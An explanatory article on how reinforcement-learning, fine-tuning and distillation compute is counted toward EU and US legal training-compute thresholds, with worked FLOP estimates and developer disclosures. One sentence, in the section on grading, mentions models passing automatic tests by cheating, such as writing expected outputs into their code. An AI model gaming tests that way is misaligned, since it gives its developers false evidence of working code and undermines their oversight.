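# Counting reinforcement-learning and fine-tuning compute toward AI training thresholds

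## Training compute and the laws that use it as a trigger

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States use it as a trigger for legal duties. When a model's total passes a fixed number, the company responsible for the model must do things such as publish its safety practices or report serious incidents. The total matters mainly to the few companies that build the largest language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Nearly all of the operations used to go into one large training run, so few people needed to ask exactly what the total included. Developers now do much more training after that run, and how they count it can determine whether a law applies.

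Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Each is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. The American laws also count operations on whole numbers. Chip makers use a nearly identical abbreviation for operations per second, which is a speed, but every legal threshold is a total. Lawmakers write these totals as powers of ten, so 10^26 is ten times 10^25 and a thousand times 10^23.

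The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a worked estimate for an unnamed language model, small by current standards, whose training took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, a common type of AI processor. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, the training used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At that speed, 10,000 H100s would take a little over three weeks to perform 10^25 FLOP and nearly eight months to perform 10^26 FLOP.

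### How developers train a language model

A language model uses millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn input text into output. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is gibberish. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and computer code. At each point the model guesses the next token, a step called the forward pass. In the backward pass, the training software measures how far off the guess was and works backward through the model to find the small change in each parameter that would have improved it. A pre-trained model can continue almost any text, but it is poor at following instructions.

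Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller or more specialised set of examples. A developer might use several thousand questions with good answers to make a text-predicting model act as an assistant, or a collection of contracts to make a model better at legal work.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempt at a task, called a rollout, instead of imitating a supplied text. A program or a second model scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For a mathematics problem, the score may depend only on whether the final answer is right. One problem can take dozens of attempts, so some of the operations go into writing text and the rest into learning from it. Post-training covers all training after pre-training on the same model, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

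Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text or other material that a model produced. In distillation, they train one model, often a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of another, called the parent model. Some developers publish their models' parameters (weights), and anyone can download these open-weight models and train them further.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A legislator who wants to reach only the most capable models would ideally measure capability, but this is hard to do early. According to *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act, a model's full range of capabilities may become clear only after it goes on the market or into use. When the European Commission wrote its guidelines, it decided that it could not precisely list the tasks a general-purpose model must be able to perform.

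Developers know roughly how many operations a large training run will use before it starts, because they have to reserve the chips in advance. The European Commission expects them to make this estimate before pre-training starts. Governments can therefore act before the run as well. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 proposal for governing frontier AI, would let a compute threshold trigger an audit or a risk assessment before the run begins, without burdening developers of smaller models.

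Training compute also reflects both model size and data in a single number. A model's performance depends on its number of parameters and the amount of training data, and training compute is typically proportional to the product of the two. A legislator can therefore set one threshold instead of separate ones for size and data.

Finally, compute has roughly tracked capability. Recital 111 of the AI Act describes it as one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities, given the state of the art when the Act came into force. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), following earlier work by the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, treats a threshold as an initial filter that selects models for closer examination, which then establishes whether they are dangerous. Few defenders of compute thresholds expect them to do more than this. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect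 proxy", and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says lawmakers rely on it despite reasonable criticism mainly because it makes potentially dangerous models easy to identify in advance.

California's frontier AI law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third, because regulators depend on figures that developers report about themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical mechanism for checking those figures in any of the jurisdictions it compared.

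These arguments were based on pre-training, which made up nearly all of the computing behind a leading model when the White House chose 10^26 in October 2023 and the AI Act's negotiators settled on 10^25 that December. The Commission's guidelines still reflect this focus on pre-training. Their eight worked estimates multiply parameters by training tokens, or chip-hours by chip speed, and none has a separate entry for reinforcement learning.

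### The thresholds in December 2026

| Threshold | Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | European Commission guidelines on the AI Act | Guidelines not binding; the duties behind them apply | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, Article 51 | In force | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce systemic risks |
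| 10^26 operations | California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Transparency report for each new model; safety framework from large developers |
| 10^26 operations | New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports |
| 10^26 operations | Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit |
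| 10^26 operations | US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Report training runs and safety tests to the federal government |
| 10^26 operations | US AI Diffusion Framework (2025) | Withdrawn: the Commerce Department announced its rescission in May 2025 | Export licence for the weights of closed models |

The lower of the two European thresholds helps a company work out whether it has a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The threshold is only indicative. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, falls outside the category because it can only transcribe speech.

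The higher threshold is in the Act itself, and it survived the 2026 amendments, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced, which makes it a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market) can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission.

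American state laws rely more heavily on the compute threshold. A foundation model, meaning a broadly trained model with many uses, is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. California's definition contains no rebuttable presumption and doesn't let officials add models that fall below the threshold. Developers of frontier models have heavier duties, including the safety framework, only if they and their affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Davis Polk, a law firm, describes New York's threshold as identical to California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely followed both.

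State laws have partly replaced the federal rules, which are no longer in force. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the three laws could become a de facto national standard without federal legislation. It also warns that they may be challenged under a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers onerous.

### Which operations, over what period, and whose

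A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is hard to apply unless the law also specifies which operations count toward it, over what period, and whose operations they are. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses 2.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, with 0.6 × 10^24 for generating rollouts and 1.9 × 10^24 for updating the parameters. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European threshold.

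If only the operations that adjust parameters count, the total drops to 9.9 × 10^24 and the model is under the threshold. If only pre-training counts, it is well under. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that specialists disagree about what to count. Some would count only pre-training, while others would add post-training and even inference, the computing that a finished model uses to answer its users.

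The choice mattered less before reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning, typically on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The rollouts in this training can run to thousands of tokens each, and generating them takes the same kind of calculation as answering a customer, so only their purpose makes them training. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the existing thresholds don't count inference compute, and suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or makes repeated attempts.

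The total also depends on when the count stops. If the company in the example releases its model halfway through the reinforcement learning, the total on release day is 9.25 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model crosses the threshold after customers have started using it. A law that stops the count at release would miss the crossing. Pre-training has a fairly clear beginning and end, but a developer can resume reinforcement learning on the same model whenever it has new tasks to train on, and sell several versions along the way. An estimate made before pre-training cannot include work that nobody has planned yet. The Commission therefore asks providers whose first estimate falls below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute for as long as the model is in development or use.

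If the first company instead publishes the weights after pre-training and a second company does the reinforcement learning, neither uses 10^25 FLOP, though the finished model is the same. The second company's compute is also slightly less than a third of the first company's, the threshold above which the Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider in its own right.

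Reasoning models have made it more attractive to build on another company's model, because a company can add a valuable ability without paying for the pre-training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight reasoning model, R1, and used R1's outputs to fine-tune smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta, a process called distillation. The smaller models gained much of R1's skill at mathematics with a fraction of the computing. Lawmakers have to decide whether any of the operations used to create R1 should count toward the smaller models' totals.

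## Counting the operations in a reinforcement-learning run

Developers can estimate training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the chips that trained it. Both methods are fairly simple for pre-training but harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because the developer discards much of the text the model generates and other models often do supporting work.

### Estimating from the model and its data

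Most parameters in a language model do the same small job. Each multiplies an incoming number, and the result goes into a running sum. This takes two operations, so a forward pass costs about 2 × parameters for every token. The backward pass does two such calculations per parameter: one carries the error signal back to the previous layer, and the other finds how the parameter itself should change. It therefore costs about 4 × parameters per token. Adding the two passes gives the standard formula:

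training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this estimate to study how models improve with size, data and compute, and the European Commission cites the paper for it. The estimate leaves out minor steps such as rescaling numbers between layers. If a developer freezes part of the model during fine-tuning, each frozen parameter requires about four operations per token instead of six, because the software still passes the error signal back but doesn't calculate a change to the parameter.

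A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into blocks called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them, so the other experts do no arithmetic for that token. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, therefore recommends counting only the active parameters, which are those a token passes through.

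Whether the calculation uses active or total parameters can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token. Its pre-training on 23.8 trillion tokens comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with active parameters, a third of the European threshold of 10^25. With total parameters, it comes to 7.2 × 10^25, seven times the threshold. The Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters but is offered only for dense models, where the two numbers are the same.

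### Estimating from the chips

The second method needs no details about the model:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations per second a chip can perform in theory. Utilisation is the share of that speed the training achieves. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. Peak speed depends on the number format. A chip can typically do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the developer has to use the peak for the format it trained in. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format.

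The two estimates can differ, as they do for Beam, which Reflection AI pre-trained over 21.9 days on 6,144 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second. Average utilisation was 18%. Multiplying these figures gives 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 40% more than the architecture estimate. Most of the gap comes from the 23% of the period when the chips were restarting after faults, repeating lost work or doing other jobs. Excluding that time lowers the estimate to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, within a tenth of the architecture estimate. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

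Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates so that regulators can compare them. A regulator could catch downtime or an arithmetic mistake this way, but would need a separate measurement of utilisation to find operations missing from the architecture formula. This is because developers usually report *model FLOP utilisation*, which Reflection AI calculates by taking 6 × active parameters for each token and dividing by the chips' peak speed. Multiplying this percentage by chip time and peak speed gives the architecture estimate again, with the same omissions.

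### One step of reinforcement learning

Each cycle of a reinforcement-learning run starts with a batch of tasks, and the model generates several attempts, called rollouts, at each one. Every token of a rollout needs a forward pass, which takes about 2 operations per parameter. There is no backward pass yet because the rollouts haven't been scored. The model also has to process the task and anything its tools return, such as a web page or an error message. Processing this text takes about as much compute per token as generating a rollout, so a count of sampled tokens should include it.

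The software then turns the rollouts' scores into a training signal. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), it compares each rollout with the others for the same task by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 rollouts succeed, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, which pushes the model toward the successful attempts. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every rollout gets zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Developers often drop these groups, but the model has already used the full generation budget on them, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) points out.

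Some methods also use a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The software runs it over the rollouts to measure how far the new model has drifted from it, and penalises large drift. This adds one forward pass, at 2 × parameters per token if the two models are the same size.

Finally, the training software runs the remaining rollouts forward and backward through the model and updates the parameters, at 6 × parameters per token. The forward pass here repeats work from the generation stage. Developers normally generate text with one program and train with another, and the training program needs its own intermediate results for the backward pass. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) puts the cost of sampling and updating into one formula:

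reinforcement-learning compute ≈ 2 × parameters × sampled tokens + 6 × parameters × updated tokens

If the developer keeps every rollout, this comes to 8 operations per parameter per token, the figure in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026). A reference pass raises it to 10. According to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), it rises to 12 if the software calculates the earlier model's token probabilities in a separate pass. For the small model in that paper, the extra pass raises the total for a run from 4.4 × 10^17 to 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP.

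*Neural Thickets* (2026) also uses 8 operations per parameter for GRPO, but it includes a reference pass and leaves out the separate generation pass. Two developers could therefore both report "8 per parameter" for different calculations.

### A worked example

For example, a developer might pre-train a dense model with 10^11 parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens and then start reinforcement learning, in which the model samples 4 × 10^12 tokens. The developer might discard three quarters of those tokens, run a reference model over the rest and update the original model on them.

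| Work | Tokens | Operations per parameter per token | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1.5 × 10^13 | 6 | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Updates on the kept rollouts | 10^12 | 6 | 6 × 10^23 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Sampling all the rollouts | 4 × 10^12 | 2 | 8 × 10^23 | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| Reference pass on the kept rollouts | 10^12 | 2 | 2 × 10^23 | 1.06 × 10^25 |

The model stays below the 10^25 FLOP threshold if the rule counts only updates, but exceeds it if the rule also counts sampling, with or without the reference pass. Discarded rollouts account for 6 × 10^23 of the 8 × 10^23 FLOP used for sampling. If the rule counted sampling only for the rollouts the developer kept, the total would be 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, still under the threshold.

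Developers can discard a much larger share than this. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained an agent with 8.19 billion parameters, using 89% of the operations for generation and 11% for updates. These percentages imply that the model read or wrote about 24 tokens during generation for every token it trained on, compared with four in the example. At that ratio, generation in the example would take nearly 5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than half as much as pre-training.

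The gap can be even wider when a model searches through many possibilities before choosing. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its search used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to produce each move, while training on the move used only about 10^11 FLOP, so counting only the updates would have missed more than 99% of the operations.

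### Other computing around the run

The example assumes that scoring takes no compute, which is realistic for arithmetic problems but not for essays or research reports. When a reward model does the scoring, it has to read the rollouts, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter of the reward model for each token. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts this as part of the compute for generating rollouts. If the developer in the example used a reward model as large as the main model to read every rollout, scoring would add 8 × 10^23 FLOP and bring the total to 1.14 × 10^25.

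Some methods train a second model alongside the first. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a value model, or critic, predicts how well an attempt will turn out, and the software uses the prediction to identify attempts that did better than expected. *Neural Thickets* estimates that a value model as large as the main one raises the compute from 8 to 14 operations per parameter per token. Developers may also have trained the reward or value model before the run, which takes additional compute.

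General-purpose language models can act as graders too. Reflection AI used one to inspect rollouts that had passed their automatic tests, because a model can pass by cheating, for example by writing the expected output into its program. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), researchers trained a small model to suggest ideas and scored each idea by having a large frozen model try to solve the problem with it. A typical training step lasted 413 seconds, of which the large model took around 300, grading about 85, and updating the small model about 10. Nearly all the computing in that run therefore took place in models that the researchers weren't training.

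If a grader runs on another company's servers, the developer may know what the grading cost but not how many operations it took. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* leaves its grader out of the total, even though some responses needed two calls and the researchers had to repeat calls that failed.

A model learning to program also has to run its code, so the developer provides isolated computers called sandboxes. Reflection AI spread its sandboxes over more than 20 computing clusters. Compiling a program and running its tests takes computation that can't be calculated from a parameter count. Preparing the tasks takes computation too. Reflection AI started with several million tasks and used models to find those with unclear instructions or weak tests before cutting the pool to nearly one million.

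Memory limits can also add operations. Training software normally stores the intermediate results of the forward pass for use in the backward pass. For long rollouts these can take up too much memory, so the software deletes them and recalculates them when needed. Full recomputation adds roughly one forward pass, which raises the count for an update from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token. Reflection AI used full recomputation for long-context reinforcement learning and excludes the extra operations from its utilisation figures.

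The count also depends on whether it includes failed runs. A developer may test several reward schemes on small models, abandon a large run halfway through, or go back to an earlier version after a hardware fault. Erben and colleagues would leave out experimental branches that contribute nothing to the final parameters. Applying this rule still requires deciding where an experiment ends and the final run begins, particularly if the developer reuses the experiment's rollouts.

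### Why long rollouts cost more than the formula predicts

The formula 6 × parameters × tokens leaves out part of the cost of attention, the mechanism that lets a token draw on the text before it. At every layer, the model compares each new token with the earlier ones and combines information from them. This work grows with the length of the text but uses no extra parameters. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the full cost of a forward pass, per token, as:

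2 × parameters + 2 × layers × context length × width

Context length is the number of tokens in the text. Width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token as it passes between layers. A standard dense model has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, so dividing the second term by the first gives the extra cost as a fraction of the usual estimate:

extra cost of attention ≈ context length ÷ (12 × width)

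The backward pass roughly doubles both terms, so the same fraction applies to training. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used texts of 1,024 tokens, for which the extra compute is under 1% in a model with a width of 12,288. They dropped the term, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) describes this as the usual practice. For a rollout of 100,000 tokens in the same model, the formula omits compute equal to 68% of its estimate.

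The correction is usually small in pre-training. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large dense model from Meta, Erben and colleagues compare a simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Reflection AI puts the omitted attention work at about 2% of Beam's pre-training operations. The share is low partly because the company prevented tokens from attending to earlier, unrelated documents packed into the same training sequence.

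In the worked example, a model with 10^11 parameters and a width of 12,288 would have about 55 layers. If all its rollouts were 100,000 tokens long, reinforcement-learning compute would rise from 1.6 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the full total would rise to 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP. The total for pre-training and updates alone would be almost exactly at the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so even a 6% correction to pre-training would put it over.

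Using the average rollout length can underestimate attention compute, which grows with the square of each rollout's length. Suppose half the rollouts are 10,000 tokens long and half are 190,000. The average is still 100,000, but the extra compute rises from 68% to 123%. This percentage also tends to be larger in mixture-of-experts models, which have fewer active parameters for the same width and number of layers. It is smaller in models that restrict how far back attention can reach. Erben and colleagues recommend more detailed formulas if developers come to train mainly on sequences of 100,000 tokens or more.

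The Commission meant to limit the simple formula to cases where attention is negligible, but its guidelines appear to misstate the condition. Footnote 13 treats a dense model as large enough if it has significantly more *parameters* than one twelfth of the context length, whereas Kaplan and colleagues compare one twelfth of the context length with the model's *width*. For a context of 100,000 tokens, the footnote requires significantly more than 8,333 parameters, which any modern language model has many times over. The correct test compares 8,333 with a width of 12,288, and these are much too close for attention to be negligible. Even the smallest language model in the Commission's worked estimates, with 600 million parameters, would pass the footnote's test until its context approached 7.2 billion tokens.

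This probably matters less because the guidelines separately expect a provider's overall estimate to be accurate within 30%. In the worked example, the omitted attention operations are about 10% of the full total. But a developer that trained mostly on very long rollouts could exceed the 30% margin by using a formula that the footnote seems to approve.

### Why chip-hours are a poor guide to generation

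A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which can take far longer than the arithmetic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model writing a single response on an A100, an older AI chip. The parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and the chip can read 2,000 gigabytes per second, so it produces about 14 tokens per second. Each token takes 140 billion operations, so the chip runs at only 0.6% of its peak speed.

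Developers raise utilisation by generating many rollouts together, so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) models this for a dense model with 110 billion parameters. Generating 32 times as many rollouts at once makes each step only 2.32 times as long, so the chips produce nearly 14 times as many tokens per second. Training on 32 times as much text, by contrast, takes 32 times as long, because arithmetic is already the bottleneck. Batching has limits because the chips must also store and read data about the earlier text of every rollout, and the amount of data grows with the rollout's length.

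Uneven rollout lengths waste more time when the update has to wait for every rollout, because chips with short ones finish early and sit idle. In *History Rhymes* (2025), the first chip to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation stage. Generation took 84% to 91% of the running time when responses could be up to 16,000 tokens long, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% to 58% in their own tests, where responses were shorter. Reflection AI overlapped generation and training to avoid this waiting, and still used 3.9 to 5.4 generation chips for every training chip.

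These are shares of time and hardware, which can differ widely from shares of operations. Suppose the developer in the worked example uses H100 chips at 40% utilisation for pre-training and 5% for generation. Pre-training takes 6.3 million chip-hours and generation takes 4.5 million. Generation needs 71% as much chip time as pre-training but performs 9% as many operations. If the developer applied the 40% figure to all its chip-hours, it would overstate the operations in generation eightfold, and its estimate for the whole model would rise from 1.06 × 10^25 to about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

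Training software doesn't always log utilisation for every stage of a run. *Planner-R1* (2025) used VERL, a reinforcement-learning framework that logged utilisation for parameter updates but not for rollouts or the reference pass. The researchers could use these logs to estimate only the operations in updates, and they left the other two stages out of their total.

Counting tokens avoids most of these problems. *Divergent Paths* recorded the exact number of tokens the model read and wrote in each rollout, so idle chips did not affect its estimate. Token counts need correcting when developers use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. The main model also performs operations on the drafted tokens it rejects, which never appear in the rollout.

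Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation because it is simple and reveals less about a company's model and data. They acknowledge that it cannot separate different kinds of work running on the same chips. This is a serious drawback for reinforcement learning, because a regulator needs token counts for each model and each stage if it wants to include updates but exclude grading, or to check a claim about discarded rollouts.

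## How much compute developers spend after pre-training

Until late 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for everything that followed, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute with a large public database of AI models and their training compute. Post-training's share has grown since then. Some smaller developers publish a breakdown, but the companies with the largest models mostly don't, so figures for their models are outside estimates.

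DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, shows the older pattern. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 chip-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. Post-training took less than 0.2% of the chip time. DeepSeek also distilled reasoning ability into V3 from its R1 series, but the list has no entry for training those models.

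### The first reasoning models

OpenAI's o1 did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on hard science and mathematics questions. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the gain to a new kind of training rather than to much more compute. But when OpenAI later announced o3, it showed a chart of mathematics competition scores against training compute, in which o3 used ten times as much compute as o1.

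The presenters didn't explain what the compute axis included. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concludes that it almost certainly shows only reinforcement-learning compute. The chart includes an early version of o1 that used about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but still scored around 25%, which would be very unlikely if that were all its training compute. OpenAI gave no absolute figure for either model.

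DeepSeek disclosed more about R1, which scored about as well as o1. Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI, estimated that R1's reinforcement learning generated about 2 trillion tokens and used 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 20% of V3's pre-training. DeepSeek's own figures, published in *Nature* in September 2025, imply much less compute. The company put the cost at $294,000, or 147,000 H800 chip-hours at $2 an hour. Even running nonstop at full 16-bit speed, those chips could have performed only 5.2 × 10^23 operations. At 5% to 20% utilisation, they would have performed between 3 × 10^22 and 10^23, or 1% to 3.5% of V3's pre-training. The total could be up to twice as high if the chips used 8-bit numbers, but Erdil's estimate still looks several times too large.

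Other reasoning models were trained with even less reinforcement-learning compute. Nvidia reported 140,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Epoch AI converts to about 10^23 FLOP, under 1% of the pre-training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, the model Nvidia started from. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI estimates under 10^20 FLOP, less than 0.01% of pre-training, using an average response length it read off a graph. Both companies had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by other models. Nvidia used DeepSeek's R1 and Microsoft used OpenAI's o3-mini, so much of the reinforcement learning behind their models' skill had taken place at DeepSeek and OpenAI.

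In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that spending on reinforcement learning was still "small for all players" and that companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI calculates that this much would buy more than 10^26 FLOP, enough to pass the American threshold without any pre-training. But the calculation uses the price and efficiency of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, and reinforcement learning gets fewer operations from each chip-hour.

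xAI claimed the largest increase that year. It said that it had used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as on Grok 3, as reported by Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. A slide at the launch also suggested, somewhat ambiguously, that Grok 4's reinforcement learning had used as much compute as its pre-training. Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's total at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An even split would put each stage at 2.5 × 10^26, so Grok 4 would be over the American threshold on pre-training alone.

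Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. For example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. These figures are illustrative and based on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark. They also cover only the final training run. If experiments are included, OpenAI may well have used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

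Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, a developer that spends 1% as much compute on post-training as on pre-training would spend equal amounts on both in eight months. Total training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so post-training compute could not keep growing this fast for long. Epoch AI expected growth in post-training compute to slow to the overall rate by about 2026.

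### What developers have reported in 2026

Reports from smaller developers in 2026 show little sign that post-training compute matches pre-training compute. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that post-training used about 4,000 of 250,000 chip-hours, or 1.6%. Chip utilisation was lower during post-training, so its share of operations was smaller, at 3.6 × 10^20 of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.6%.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 53,000 chip-hours of training. Fine-tuning took about 17,200 of these, or about a third, and reinforcement learning took 763, or 1.4%. Most of the rest went to continued pre-training, which extends the broad training of an existing model. Counting only reinforcement learning would therefore leave out nearly all of the recorded compute. The figures exclude discarded runs, retries and the computing used to translate training data.

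Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, built its latest models around reinforcement learning. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) puts the cost of this training at $2.6 million for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and $0.9 million for the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash. Generating rollouts accounted for 43.8% of Pro's cost, updating the model for 43.5% and grading for 12.7%. Each training step used about 25,000 rollouts, averaging well over 100,000 tokens each.

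Comparing these sums with pre-training requires some assumptions. Pro has 42 billion active parameters, and Xiaomi pre-trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, $2.6 million would rent 1.3 million chip-hours. Utilisation is less certain. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in its main text but 1% to 10% in its appendix. If Xiaomi's chips were as fast as H800s, utilisation of 1% to 20% would give between 5 × 10^22 and 9 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 1% to 12% of pre-training.

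Reinforcement learning's share of the cost is higher than its share of the compute. Assuming the same chips and price, and 25% utilisation, Pro's pre-training would have cost about $17 million, and reinforcement learning would have added about 15% to that. Between these two stages, Xiaomi also mid-trained the model on examples of AI agents at work, which neither figure includes.

Developers can measure this work more directly. *Thomson* (2026) reports compute using the hardware method in the European Commission's guidelines. Its developers set aside 32 chips during each reinforcement-learning stage for a language model that judged the answers, and counted those chips for the whole stage. They measured utilisation while training the small model and used the same values for the large one, so the large model's total is still partly an estimate.

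Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has the highest reported share of compute spent after pre-training. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports Cursor's statement that it used more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the base model. Cursor's case is a poor guide to the leading laboratories, though Digital Applied, a consultancy, takes it as evidence that their post-training now uses more compute than pre-training. Cursor wanted a model for one kind of work, and for a later version it started from weights that another company had already trained.

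That version, Composer 2.5, builds on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Digital Applied (2026) repeats an estimate by DataCamp, an education company, that about 85% of the finished model's compute came from Cursor. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor first continued pre-training on a large collection of code, so the 85% includes pre-training as well as reinforcement learning.

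### What more reinforcement learning buys

Pre-training has well-studied scaling laws, which let a developer predict a model's performance from its compute. Reinforcement learning had nothing comparable before *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 400,000 chip-hours of experiments. The researchers varied common design choices and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

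score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^steepness)

The midpoint is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. Suppose a model starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and a steepness of 1. It scores 40% at the midpoint, 50% with three times as much compute and 56% with nine times as much. Another tripling would add less than 3 points.

To test the curve, Khatri and colleagues ran their best recipe for 100,000 chip-hours on a dense model with 8 billion parameters and for 50,000 chip-hours on a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. Curves fitted to the earlier part of training closely predicted the rest. A developer can therefore use a short run to estimate whether a long one is worth the money and roughly how much compute it will need.

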